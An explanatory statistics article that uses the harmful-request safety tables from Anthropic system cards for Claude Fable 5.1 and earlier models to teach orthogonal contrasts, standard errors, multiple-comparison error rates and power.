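# Orthogonal contrasts and all-pairs scorecards for comparing a new safety-tuned model with several existing models

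## Safety tables in system cards and the statistics needed to read them

Developers of large language models tune each new model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and before release they test how well the tuning worked. They publish the results in a system card (also called a model card), a document that accompanies the model and can exceed two hundred pages. Much of the safety evidence is in tables, which have one row for the new model and other rows for several existing models, called the incumbents.

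A reader who wants to know whether the new model is safer can use a system card's safety table in two ways. They can compare any row with any other, which treats the table as an all-pairs scorecard, or they can choose a few questions beforehand and compute a contrast for each, which is a weighted difference between the models' scores. The choice affects how often people mistake chance for a real difference in safety and how precise a claim the developer can make.

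### The Claude Fable 5.1 table

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) contains a typical example. Anthropic sent harmful requests to Fable 5.1 and four earlier models and reported each model's harmless response rate, the share of those requests for which the model's answer did not assist the harm.

| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
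| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not available there |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

Other companies' software uses a model through the API (application programming interface). "No system prompt" means that the model received none of the standing instructions an operator normally places before a conversation. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chat service, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. For both columns, Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

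Each request is a single message. The requests span 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. A grader marks every answer as harmless or not, and the overall rate pools the marks.

Anthropic describes the grading as deliberately conservative. In one example, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many such answers discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because of the procedural detail. Requests about illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a test with fewer of them would probably have shown a smaller gap. Anthropic also revises the test from time to time, so the older models' scores in this table differ from those in their own system cards. Scores within this table are comparable with each other,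 but those from different cards may not be.

Anthropic prints the highest rate in each column in bold and underlines the second highest. On the API, Mythos 5 ranks first and Fable 5 second, 0.15 points behind. But according to the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. Since Anthropic ran the test without its production safeguards, the gap is probably noise. On Claude.ai, Fable 5 is in bold because its rate is 0.01 points higher than Fable 5.1's. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used the same marks in its tables on demographic bias and warned in the captions that they ignore the margin of error. The caption of the Fable 5.1 table has no such warning.

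### Ten comparisons and one decision

Five models make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Four involve Fable 5.1, and the other six compare existing models with each other. The Claude.ai column has four models, which adds six more pairs. A table with the same layout on the next page of the card gives the rate at which the models refuse benign requests. It adds another 16 pairs, for a total of 32 comparisons across the two tables.

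A release decision may depend only on whether Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests at least as well as the models customers already use, taken together. On the API it appears not to, since it scored below all four existing models. On Claude.ai it scored level with Fable 5 and above Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Whoever asks the question has to choose both the comparison and the setting before seeing the figures, because otherwise the developer can pick the setting where the new model looks better.

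### What the ± may stand for

Whether the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is more than chance depends on how precisely the test measured each model's harmless response rate. An item is one prompt, and a run is one attempt by one model at one item. A run scores 1 if the answer was harmless and 0 if it was not. The harmless response rate is the sample mean of these scores, which is their sum divided by the number of runs. It estimates an underlying rate, the one the model would show over the whole range of requests from which the items came.

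Another draw of items would have given a slightly different sample mean. So would a second attempt at the same items, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If the runs are independent of one another, the formula is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the sample mean and n the number of runs. Anthropic's table does not give n, but invented numbers show how the formula behaves. A model with a rate of 96.34% over 2,500 runs has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. Over 10,000 runs it falls to 0.19. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

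A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the sample mean to 1.96 above it. If Anthropic repeated the test many times with fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. The interval accounts only for random error. If the grader is too strict, the measured rate will be too low by a similar amount in every repetition, and running the test more times will not correct it.

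Neither the table nor its caption defines the ±. It could be one standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, often called the margin of error. Anthropic uses "margin of error" when discussing the card's child-safety results, which have the same format. This suggests that the ± is the wider measure but doesn't prove it.

The child-safety table also has clues to the formula. Fable 5.1 has a rate of 99.90% (± 0.15), so its range extends above 100%, while the models with a perfect score have no ± at all. Both would follow from a symmetric formula like the one above, which gives a standard error of zero when every run succeeds. That zero is an artefact of the formula, because a model that passes every item in a finite test can still fail the next one.

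### Testing a difference

A test of the gap between two models starts from a null hypothesis, usually that their underlying rates are equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 and call the gap statistically significant.

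For two independent sample means, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Dividing the gap by it gives the number of standard errors that separate the two models, and the normal distribution turns that number into a p-value. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API, the result depends heavily on what the ± means:

| | If ± is half of a 95% interval | If ± is one standard error |
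|---|---|---|
| 95% interval, Fable 5.1 | 93.94% to 95.40% | 93.24% to 96.10% |
| 95% interval, Opus 5 | 96.18% to 96.50% | 96.03% to 96.65% |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.38 points | 0.75 points |
| Gap in standard errors | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| p-value | about 0.00001 | about 0.025 |

Either way, the gap is significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold, so Fable 5.1 probably does give harmful answers to these requests more often than Opus 5. But the strength of the evidence depends heavily on which reading is correct. The simplest correction for making ten comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.005, which a p-value of 0.00001 would easily meet and a p-value of 0.025 would not. One line in the caption could state which reading is correct.

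The right-hand column also shows why it is risky to judge significance by whether error bars overlap. The two intervals there overlap slightly, between 96.03% and 96.10%, yet the test rejects the null hypothesis. This can happen because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the two models' results are independent of each other. The second assumption is doubtful if both models received the same prompts. The ± value for Fable 5.1 is more than three times as large as any other in its column, which may reflect fewer runs or more variable results.

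Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for one underlying model. Their scores differ by 0.15 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.3 if the ± is half the width of a 95% interval and about 0.6 if it is one standard error. The test does not reject the null hypothesis, which is very likely true here. If it is true, a p-value below 0.05 would have been a false positive, the rejection of a true null hypothesis. With a threshold of 0.05, each test where there is no real difference has a 5% chance of producing a false positive.

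The 5% false positive rate applies to one test at a time. In two independent tests where no real difference exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The probability of at least one false positive in a group of tests is called the family-wise error rate, and it rises with each added comparison unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests.

The opposite mistake is to miss a difference that exists. The power of a test is the probability that it will reject the null hypothesis when there is a real difference of a given size. Power is rarely a concern for gaps of several points in an evaluation as precise as the single-turn one, but system cards also contain much smaller evaluations. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported how often models behaved appropriately throughout simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Opus 5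 did so in 69% of conversations (± 9) and Mythos 5 in 54% (± 14).

That is a 15-point gap on a serious subject. Even under the more favourable assumption, that the ± is half the width of a 95% interval, the p-value is about 0.08 and the difference is not significant. A test with this precision has only about 42% power to detect a true gap of 15 points. Raising the power to 80%, a common target, would take about two and a half times as many conversations.

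Low power matters most when a developer wants to report that nothing has got worse. In the multi-turn child-safety test without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of conversations (± 6) and Mythos 5 in 89% (± 5). Anthropic describes these results as within the margin of error of recent models. If each ± is half the width of a 95% interval, the interval for the change from Mythos 5 to Fable 5.1 runs from a fall of nearly 13 points to a rise of nearly 3. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a decline that most people would want to know about. To claim "no worse", a developer needs a test designed for that purpose, with the largest tolerable shortfall fixed in advance.

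### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Anthropic's table does not define its ±, but it still gives readers more information about uncertainty than most published benchmarks do. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts coded 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The articles came from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

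The figure is approximate. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles, and agreement averaged 0.52 across the categorical questions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and covers research papers, so it is weak evidence about what developers now do in system cards. Practice there varies even within a single document. The Opus 5 card has tables with a ± in almost every cell, but a few pages later its tables on demographic bias give scores without any.

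The formula for a standard error assumes that the items are a random sample from some larger set of requests. The same review, by Bean and colleagues, found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items and 7.0% used it for all of them, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be at hand. For a hand-picked set of prompts, the standard error describes how much the score would vary over similar hand-picked sets, but it doesn't measure how far the set is from what users actually ask.

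Anthropic has kept using the harmless response rate since the Fable 5.1 card. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a single-turn rate slightly below Opus 5's, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The card for Fable 5.2, a model released in November, still has a chapter on safeguards and harmlessness, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it under the same number as in the Fable 5.1 card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names again belong to one underlying model, so any scorecard that gives each name a row will compare that model with itself at least once.

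## What a contrast is and how to compute one

The 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is the simplest kind of contrast. It is one model's rate minus another's, and it leaves out the other three rows. A developer can also use a contrast to compare its new model with all the existing models together, which gives a single number with a single margin of error.

### The definition

Let μ₁, μ₂, …, μₖ be the underlying harmless response rates of k models. A contrast is a weighted sum of these rates in which the weights add up to zero:

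ψ = Σ cᵢμᵢ, with Σ cᵢ = 0.

Here cᵢ is the weight on model i. A weight of zero leaves a model out, and at least two weights must differ from zero. Nobody knows the underlying rates, so the analyst estimates the contrast by putting the sample means x̄ᵢ in their place:

ψ̂ = Σ cᵢx̄ᵢ.

Because the weights add up to zero, the contrast is zero whenever all the models have the same rate. For the same reason, an overly strict grader that lowers every model's score by two points does not change the contrast. A grader that is harsher on one model than on the others does distort the contrast, as Anthropic's conservative grading may have done for Fable 5.1.

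A contrast can be zero even when the models differ. Gonzalez (2008), in *Orthogonal, Planned and Unplanned Comparisons*, points out that many combinations of means give the same weighted sum. For example, if a new model has a rate of 96% and four existing models have rates of 99%, 97%, 95% and 93%, the contrast between the new model and the average of the other four is zero, although two of them are safer than the new model.

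Furr (2004), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes in Contrast Analysis*, recommends choosing a contrast's weights by taking the means that a hypothesis predicts and subtracting their average from each. Suppose a developer predicts 98% for its new model and 97% for each of four existing models. The average is 97.2%, so the weights are 0.8 for the new model and −0.2 for each existing model. Dividing them all by 0.8 gives 1 and −¼, so the contrast is the new model's rate minus the existing models' average rate.

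### Standard error, test and confidence interval

The standard error of a contrast is the square root of its variance, which follows from two rules. Multiplying a sample mean by c multiplies its variance by c². Adding or subtracting independent sample means adds their variances, so subtracting a mean increases the variance as much as adding it would.

If single runs of model i have variance σᵢ², the mean of nᵢ independent runs has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ. The standard error of the contrast is therefore

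SE = √( Σ cᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ ).

For scores of 0 and 1, σᵢ² is μᵢ(1 − μᵢ), which the analyst estimates from the sample mean. When a developer has published a standard error for each model, the contrast's standard error is √( Σ cᵢ²SEᵢ² ), and the reader does not need to know the number of runs. Using the half-widths of 95% intervals in place of the standard errors gives the half-width of the contrast's 95% interval, because each half-width is 1.96 times a standard error.

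The test then works as it does for a gap between two models. The test statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and the 95% confidence interval is ψ̂ ± 1.96 × SE. For small samples, the cutoff should come from the t distribution instead of the normal distribution, which makes it slightly larger than 1.96.

Gonzalez works through an example with four groups of ten participants, whose means are 17.2, 19.4, 15.8 and 19.0. To compare the first two groups with the last two, the weights are ½, ½, −½ and −½:

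- The estimate is 18.3 − 17.4 = 0.9.
- Gonzalez assumes that all groups have the same variance, estimated at 3.04. The squared weights add up to 1, so the standard error is √(3.04 × 1 / 10) = 0.55.
- The test statistic is 1.64, below the cutoff of 2.028 for samples of this size.
- The 95% interval runs from −0.22 to 2.02, so the data do not show a difference between the two pairs of groups.

### Why the scale of the weights does not affect the test

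Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies both the estimate and its standard error by that number, so their ratio and the p-value stay the same. Furr uses this to simplify the arithmetic, turning weights of 5 and −5 into 1 and −1. Multiplying by a negative number only reverses the direction of the comparison.

The scale of the weights affects how people read the estimate. Weights of 4, −1, −1, −1 and −1 compare Fable 5.1 with the other four models in the same way as weights of 1, −¼, −¼, −¼ and −¼, but the first set gives −8.36 and the second −2.09. Someone who saw only the first figure could easily conclude that Fable 5.1 was eight percentage points worse than the other models. Published safety claims should use positive weights that add up to 1 and negative weights that add up to −1, because the estimate is then a difference between two averages in the units of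 the original score.

### Four contrasts for Fable 5.1

The table below applies four contrasts to the API column of Anthropic's results. Anthropic did not plan these contrasts. They were chosen as illustrations after the results were known, so their p-values are weaker evidence than those from planned tests. The calculations again treat the models' results as independent.

| Contrast | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Estimate, in points |
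|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model against the four incumbents | 1 | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | −2.09 ± 0.74 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ | −0.51 ± 0.18 |
| Opus 5 against Sonnet 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 ± 0.22 |
| Fable 5 against Mythos 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.15 ± 0.29 |

Each ± here combines the published ± values, so it has the same meaning as they do. In the same card's election integrity table, the ± is half the width of a 95% interval, or about twice the standard error. Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 99.67% (± 0.66) on 300 harmful prompts, which corresponds to one failure and a standard error of 0.33 points. On the 300 benign prompts, Fable 5's refusal rate on Claude.ai was 0.67% (± 0.93), which corresponds to two refusals and a standard error of 0.47 points. The other tables probably follow the same convention,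 and the p-values below assume that they do.

On harmful requests sent through the API without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers less often than the four existing models did on average. The difference was −2.09 percentage points (95% interval −2.83 to −1.35, test statistic −5.6). Fable 5.1 gave about 53 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, compared with an average of about 32 for the existing models.

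The answer is the opposite on Claude.ai, where Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 points above the average of the three available incumbents, with a margin of 0.10.

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 gave harmless answers 0.51 points less often, on average, than Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a test statistic of −5.5. This doesn't show that Anthropic's more capable models are also safer, because the two pairs were tested under different conditions. In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic says it averages the scores of Opus and Sonnet models over two settings, with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) on and off, but tests Fable and Mythos models only with thinking on. Anthropic follows the same rule in its card for Opus 5. The gap could come from the models, the thinking setting or both, and no choice of weights can separate the two using these five averages.

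**Opus 5 against Sonnet 5.** With matching thinking settings, Opus 5 gave harmless answers 0.33 percentage points less often than Sonnet 5. The p-value is about 0.003, so the difference is probably real, but it amounts to roughly three extra harmful answers per 1,000 requests. If the ± turned out to be a single standard error, the p-value would be about 0.13, and this contrast would no longer be significant at the 0.05 threshold. The first two contrasts would still be significant, and the last would still not be.

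The estimate for Fable 5 against Mythos 5 is −0.15 points, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.14, so the test found no clear difference in safety between them.

### Why more incumbents would add almost no precision

The margin of 0.74 on the first contrast comes almost entirely from Fable 5.1. Its half-width is 0.73 and its weight is 1, so it contributes 0.73² = 0.533 to the squared margin. Each of the four incumbents has a weight of −¼, which divides its squared half-width by 16. Together they contribute 0.008, less than 2% of the total.

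Comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 alone gives a margin of error of 0.75 points. Adding three more incumbents reduces it to 0.74, and no number of incumbents could bring it below 0.73. If Anthropic had measured Fable 5.1 as precisely as Opus 5, the margin would have been 0.18.

The limit still applies when all models have equally precise scores, but it is less severe. With m incumbents, the variance of the contrast is then (1 + 1/m) times the variance of one model's mean. Going from one incumbent to four cuts the standard error by about 21%, and no number of incumbents can cut it by more than 29%. A developer that wants a more precise comparison should usually use its extra runs on the new model. The reason to add incumbents is to make the baseline more representative of what people already use.

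### One underlying model as a check on noise

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so we can use their contrast to check the analysis. If Anthropic tested both under identical conditions, the true difference is zero and the estimate should usually fall within about two standard errors of zero. It is one standard error from zero. A much larger gap would have suggested that the published margins were too narrow. This result is only weak evidence that the margins are wide enough, because a gap of this size would also be unsurprising if the true standard errors were twice as large.

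The test conditions may not have been identical. In the September card, Anthropic states that it ran the harmful-request tests without its production safeguards, but this statement is about Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The API figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 match those in the June card to the second decimal, so Anthropic probably carried them over. In the June card, Anthropic reported Mythos 5 results without deployment-time safeguards but Fable 5 results with "its classifiers and model switching mechanism active". These classifiers detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology and hand the conversation to an Opus model. The quoted sentence also mentions the Claude.ai system prompt, so it may apply only to the Claude.ai column.

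If the safeguards were also active on the API, the contrast would measure their effect as well as noise. We would expect them to raise Fable 5's rate, particularly because Opus 4.8, which took over flagged cybersecurity requests, scored 97.46% in the same June table. But Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5. There is no sign of an effect, although the interval does not rule out a small one.

### How a contrast differs from an overall F-test

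Many statistics courses instead teach students to begin comparing several groups with the overall F-test from the analysis of variance, which tests the null hypothesis that all the means are equal. The F statistic compares the spread among the sample means with the spread expected from chance alone. A large value is evidence that at least some of the underlying means differ, but it does not show which ones or in which direction.

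For the API column, an F-test that allows for the models' differing precision gives an F of about 17 (p far below 0.001). If Fable 5.1 had scored 96.76%, exactly the incumbents' average, the first contrast would be zero, but F would still be about 10 and highly significant because the incumbents differ among themselves. Reversing every model's observed deviation from the precision-weighted average would make Fable 5.1 the safest of the five but leave F unchanged.

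An overall F test can be significant even when a particular difference is in the opposite direction from the one predicted, as in Furr's invented data on empathy scores. The data cover five students in each of four majors, and the overall test gives F = 21.54 with a p-value below 0.0001. One of the researcher's hypotheses is that psychology students score higher than education students. However, psychology students average 56 and education students average 62, and the contrast has a t statistic of −2.48.

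The F-test can also miss a difference that a contrast would detect. For a single contrast, F is the square of t (Newsom, 2024, *Planned Contrasts*). With equal samples, the overall F is the average of the squared t statistics from a full set of orthogonal (non-overlapping) contrasts. Gonzalez's example has three such contrasts, and their squared t statistics average 9.15, which is the overall F. A full set for five models has four contrasts. If the one that matters has a t of 2.5 and the squared t statistics of the other three average 1, as they would by chance, the overall F is 2.3. With large samples the cutoff is 2.37, so the F-test does not detect a difference, even though the contrast on its own has a p-value of about 0.01.

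Textbooks disagree about whether the overall test must come before contrasts. Newsom's course handout presents planned contrasts as a follow-up to a significant analysis of variance. Gonzalez argues that researchers can test them directly, and reports a growing view among methodologists that it is best to avoid the overall test because it gives no information about specific patterns. Gonzalez's position makes more sense for a developer with one safety question. In the five-model example, a developer who waited for a significant F would never have tested the contrast they cared about.

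## What orthogonality guarantees and what it does not

The four contrasts for Fable 5.1 are orthogonal, meaning that they split the comparison of five models into separate questions. For example, knowing how Fable 5.1 compares with the incumbents' average doesn't help a reader guess whether Opus 5 scored above Sonnet 5.

### The condition for equal samples

Suppose a developer gives every model the same number of runs and computes two contrasts, one with weights aᵢ and the other with weights bᵢ. They are orthogonal if the products of their weights add up to zero:

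Σ aᵢbᵢ = 0.

For the first two Fable 5.1 contrasts, the products are 0, −⅛, −⅛, ⅛ and ⅛, which add up to zero.

The condition comes from the covariance of the two estimates, which measures how much they vary together by chance. If the runs are independent and every model has the same variance σ² and the same number of runs n, the covariance is (σ²/n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, which is zero exactly when the products aᵢbᵢ add up to zero. Unequal samples, unequal variances and correlated models all change the formula. For instance, the margins in the Fable 5.1 table are unequal, so its four contrasts are only approximately uncorrelated, although no two have a correlation above 0.04 if the models are independent.

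Gonzalez (2023), in *Contrasts and Post Hoc Tests*, explains orthogonality as a right angle. The weights for K models are the coordinates of an arrow in K-dimensional space, and two contrasts are orthogonal if their arrows are perpendicular. At most K arrows can be mutually perpendicular. The weights 1, 1, …, 1 give the overall level of the scores and do not form a contrast, but every contrast is perpendicular to their arrow because its weights add up to zero. There can therefore be at most K − 1 mutually orthogonal contrasts, or four for five models.

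David Howell's textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons Among Treatment Means* gives a rule for finding such a set. The analyst splits the models into two branches and compares the branches, then splits each branch again, and never compares models across an earlier split. The Fable 5.1 contrasts follow this rule. The first compares the new model with the incumbents, the second compares one pair of incumbents with the other, and the last two compare the models within each pair.

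### Dividing up the variation between models

A full set of orthogonal contrasts splits the variation between the models into parts that add up exactly to the total. Suppose a new model has a harmless response rate of 96% and three existing models have rates of 94%, 92% and 90%. The average is 93%, so the models deviate from it by 3, 1, −1 and −3 points. The squares of these deviations add up to 20, which is the variation between the models per item. Multiplying by the number of items gives the between-group sum of squares in an analysis of variance.

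Each contrast accounts for a part of this total equal to (Σ aᵢx̄ᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²:

| Contrast | Weights | Weighted sum | Part of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against the three incumbents | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 12 | 144 / 12 = 12 |
| First two incumbents against the third | 0, 1, 1, −2 | 6 | 36 / 6 = 6 |
| First incumbent against the second | 0, 1, −1, 0 | 2 | 4 / 2 = 2 |
| Total | | | 20 |

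The gap between the new model and the incumbents' average accounts for 12 of the 20, or 60%. The other 40% consists of differences among the incumbents.

The University of New Hampshire course notes *Orthogonal Contrasts* apply the same method to an experiment on rice seedlings, with one untreated control and three acid treatments. The contrast between the control and the average of the acids accounts for 85% of the variation between groups. The contrast between the inorganic acid and the two organic acids accounts for another 13%, and the contrast between the two organic acids accounts for the remaining 2%.

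The total does not depend on which orthogonal set the analyst picks, but the parts do. If the developer instead compares the top two models with the bottom two, and then the models within each pair, the parts are 16, 2 and 2. The figure of 60% of the variation therefore depends on which contrast the developer chose first.

### Why the comparisons in a scorecard overlap

Pairwise comparisons don't divide the variation in this way. The four models in the example make six pairs, whose parts are 2, 8, 18, 2, 8 and 2. These add up to 40, twice the total variation of 20. Even the three parts that involve the new model add up to 28.

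The API column of the Fable 5.1 table contains ten pairwise comparisons. These form 45 pairs of comparisons, and in 30 of those pairs the two comparisons share a model. Much of the column is also redundant, because the four differences between Fable 5.1 and the incumbents determine the other six by subtraction. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 1.67 points below Opus 5 and 2.00 points below Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 must have scored 0.33 points below Sonnet 5.

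The differences "Fable 5.1 minus Opus 5" and "Fable 5.1 minus Sonnet 5" both contain whatever chance error there was in Fable 5.1's score. If s₀ is the standard error of the new model's rate and s₁ and s₂ are those of two incumbents, and the models' results are independent, the correlation between the two differences is

r = s₀² / √( (s₀² + s₁²)(s₀² + s₂²) ).

Using the published margins of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.15 in place of the standard errors gives a correlation of 0.96. If all three scores were equally precise, it would be 0.5. A developer could lower it to 0.2 by running the new model four times as often as each existing model.

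Fable 5.1's four consecutive losses in the column are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The average of the four differences is the first contrast from the previous section, which has a margin of error of 0.74 points. If the four differences were independent and had the same individual margins, their average would have a margin of 0.38.

The overlap matters more when the differences are closer to the margin of error. In the same card, Anthropic reports how the models answered single messages that could reinforce disordered eating, such as requests for calorie targets below safe levels. On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 95.69% (± 0.96) of them. It scored 1.20 points below Opus 5, 1.38 below Sonnet 5, and 2.19 below both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the same assumptions as before, all four differences are significant at the 0.05 threshold. But suppose the particular prompts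 used had, by chance, lowered Fable 5.1's score by one point, which is roughly its margin of error. Without that error, all four gaps would be a point smaller and the differences from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 would no longer be significant, so one error would have produced two apparently separate findings.

### Orthogonal tests still produce false positives

Orthogonality does not lower the family-wise error rate. Three orthogonal tests at the 0.05 threshold have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive if no real differences exist, and four have about 19%. In Gonzalez's example of 15 orthogonal tests at a threshold of 0.01, the chance is about 14%. The Bonferroni inequality gives a maximum of 15% for any 15 tests at that threshold, orthogonal or not.

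Overlapping tests can be less likely than orthogonal ones to produce any false positives. If three models have the same underlying rate, two differences with a correlation of 0.96 have about a 6% chance of producing at least one false positive, compared with nearly 10% for two orthogonal contrasts. But the false positives from overlapping tests tend to occur together. When one of the two differences is significant by chance, the other is also significant nearly three-quarters of the time. With orthogonal contrasts this happens only 5% of the time, so a second significant result is new information.

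Even tests of orthogonal contrasts are not always fully independent. In the textbook analysis, each test statistic has a different numerator but the same denominator, a pooled estimate of the random variation within groups. Gonzalez points out that this shared denominator makes the test statistics dependent even though their numerators are independent. If the pooled estimate is too small, every contrast looks more significant than it should. This can matter with ten participants per group, but the estimate hardly varies in an evaluation with thousands of runs.

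A larger problem for evaluations is that the models usually share a grader and a set of prompts. A grader that wrongly fails detailed safety advice, or prompts that over-represent one kind of request, can distort every contrast in an orthogonal set. *Orthogonal Contrasts* goes too far when it describes a full set as dividing one experiment into "separate, independent experiments", because separate experiments would have their own prompts and could use different graders.

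Orthogonality also does not protect against choosing contrasts after seeing the results. In the example with rates of 96%, 94%, 92% and 90%, a developer could use the observed deviations as weights: 3, 1, −1 and −3. That one contrast accounts for all 20 units of variation, and the two contrasts that complete the orthogonal set are exactly zero. This works for any set of scores, so an orthogonal set is not evidence that the developer planned the contrasts in advance. Furr's method uses the same arithmetic to derive weights from predicted means, but it is legitimate because the analyst makes the prediction before seeing the scores.

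### Whether orthogonality should decide which contrasts to run

Methodologists once gave orthogonality considerable weight. The conference paper *The Importance of A Priori Contrasts in Analysis of Variance Research* (1987) rates orthogonal tests as more useful than non-orthogonal ones. Thompson (1990), in *Planned versus Unplanned and Orthogonal versus Nonorthogonal Contrasts*, also prefers orthogonal contrasts but warns that they too inflate the family-wise error rate, up to a maximum the analyst can identify.

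Howell recalls in *Multiple Comparisons Among Treatment Means* that orthogonal contrasts were "a big deal" in his early years of teaching and that authors made people feel somewhat guilty for running any others. He says the attitude has since changed, and he would not give up an important contrast just because it overlaps with another. Gonzalez likewise sees nothing wrong with non-orthogonal contrasts as long as the researcher knows they are partly redundant.

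Howell's main example shows what can go wrong if orthogonality is given priority. It uses invented data with the same means as Siegel's real experiment on how rats become tolerant to morphine. The data cover five groups of eight rats and record how long each rat stands on a warm surface before licking its paws. Howell tests four contrasts. The first three are orthogonal, and the fourth overlaps with all of them. He then suggests that the fourth could be dropped, but his reason is that it has little theoretical interest: "if a contrast is not important, do not run it."

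To get a full orthogonal set, an analyst would have to replace the fourth contrast with the only one that fits, which compares rats receiving morphine for the first time with the average of two groups that had received it before. But Siegel's theory predicts that one of those two groups will react like the first-time rats and the other will not, so a comparison with their average would not answer any question raised by the theory.

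A developer can easily end up in the same position. Suppose it wants to know whether its new model is safer than its predecessor and whether it is safer than the best rival. With the models in that order, the weights are 1, −1, 0 and 1, 0, −1. The products add up to 1, so the contrasts are not orthogonal. *Orthogonal Contrasts* works through the same case with two treatments and a shared control, and replaces the two comparisons with an orthogonal pair. For the developer, that pair would be:

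- the new model against the average of the predecessor and the rival (2, −1, −1)
- the predecessor against the rival (0, 1, −1).

The second contrast doesn't involve the new model, and the first can mislead. If the new model has a rate of 95%, the predecessor 92% and the rival 97%, the new model is half a point above the average of the other two. The original comparisons would have shown that it is three points safer than the predecessor and two points less safe than the rival, which is what a customer choosing between the models needs to know. Readers could calculate these differences from the two orthogonal estimates, but few would, and the published tests would still not test the differences that matter to the customer.

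The developer should run the two comparisons it cares about, even though both include the new model. This overlap does not bias either estimate, and each confidence interval is as valid as it would be alone. But if the new model beats both the predecessor and the rival, the second win is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a lucky score for the new model would have helped in both comparisons. The developer should say that the comparisons share a model and, if possible, report the correlation between the two estimates. It also has to name the rival before the test, because the model that scores highest may owe its place partly to chance.

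### Checking what a single contrast leaves out

A developer with only one question can still use the other contrasts in an orthogonal set to check whether the contrast that answers it hides large differences. In the four-model example, the contrast between the new model and the incumbents' average accounts for 12 of the 20 units of variation. The other 8 come from differences among the incumbents, which the average hides.

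Psychologists disagree about whether to test this remainder. Richter (2015), in *Residual tests in the analysis of planned contrasts*, traces the practice to a 1997 paper by Abelson and Prentice. They recommended subtracting the contrast's sum of squares from the total between groups and testing what is left with an F-test on K − 2 degrees of freedom. If the contrast is significant and the remainder is not, the data fit the prediction. If both are significant, the data also contain a pattern that the researchers did not predict. Some later authors treated a significant remainder as a failure to support the hypothesis at all. Others, including Rosenthal and Rosnow, held that the single contrast is enough. In five psychology journals from 2013, Richter found that 6% of the empirical papers used planned contrasts to test their predictions, and half of those also tested the remainder.

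Richter argues against the test, partly because its verdict depends on the sample size. With 300 runs for each of the four invented models, the contrast is significant (p about 0.02) and the remainder is not (p about 0.16), so the developer appears to have a clean result. With 1,000 runs per model and the same rates, the p-value for the remainder falls to about 0.002. A developer who wanted a clean result would therefore have a reason to run a smaller evaluation.

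He also shows that a prediction with a non-significant remainder may not be the best one available. In his invented data, a researcher predicts that students study longer the harder they expect the exam to be. The contrast is significant (p = 0.046) and the remainder is not (p = 0.08). But a rival theory, in which students give up when the exam looks too hard, accounts for about 50% more variation.

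Richter also objects that the remainder often has no sensible interpretation. This is less of a problem for a safety comparison, because the remainder there consists of the differences among the incumbents. A significant remainder doesn't refute the claim that the new model is safer than their average, but it is a sign that the average may describe any particular incumbent poorly. In the example, the new model is four points above the average but only two points above the safest incumbent.

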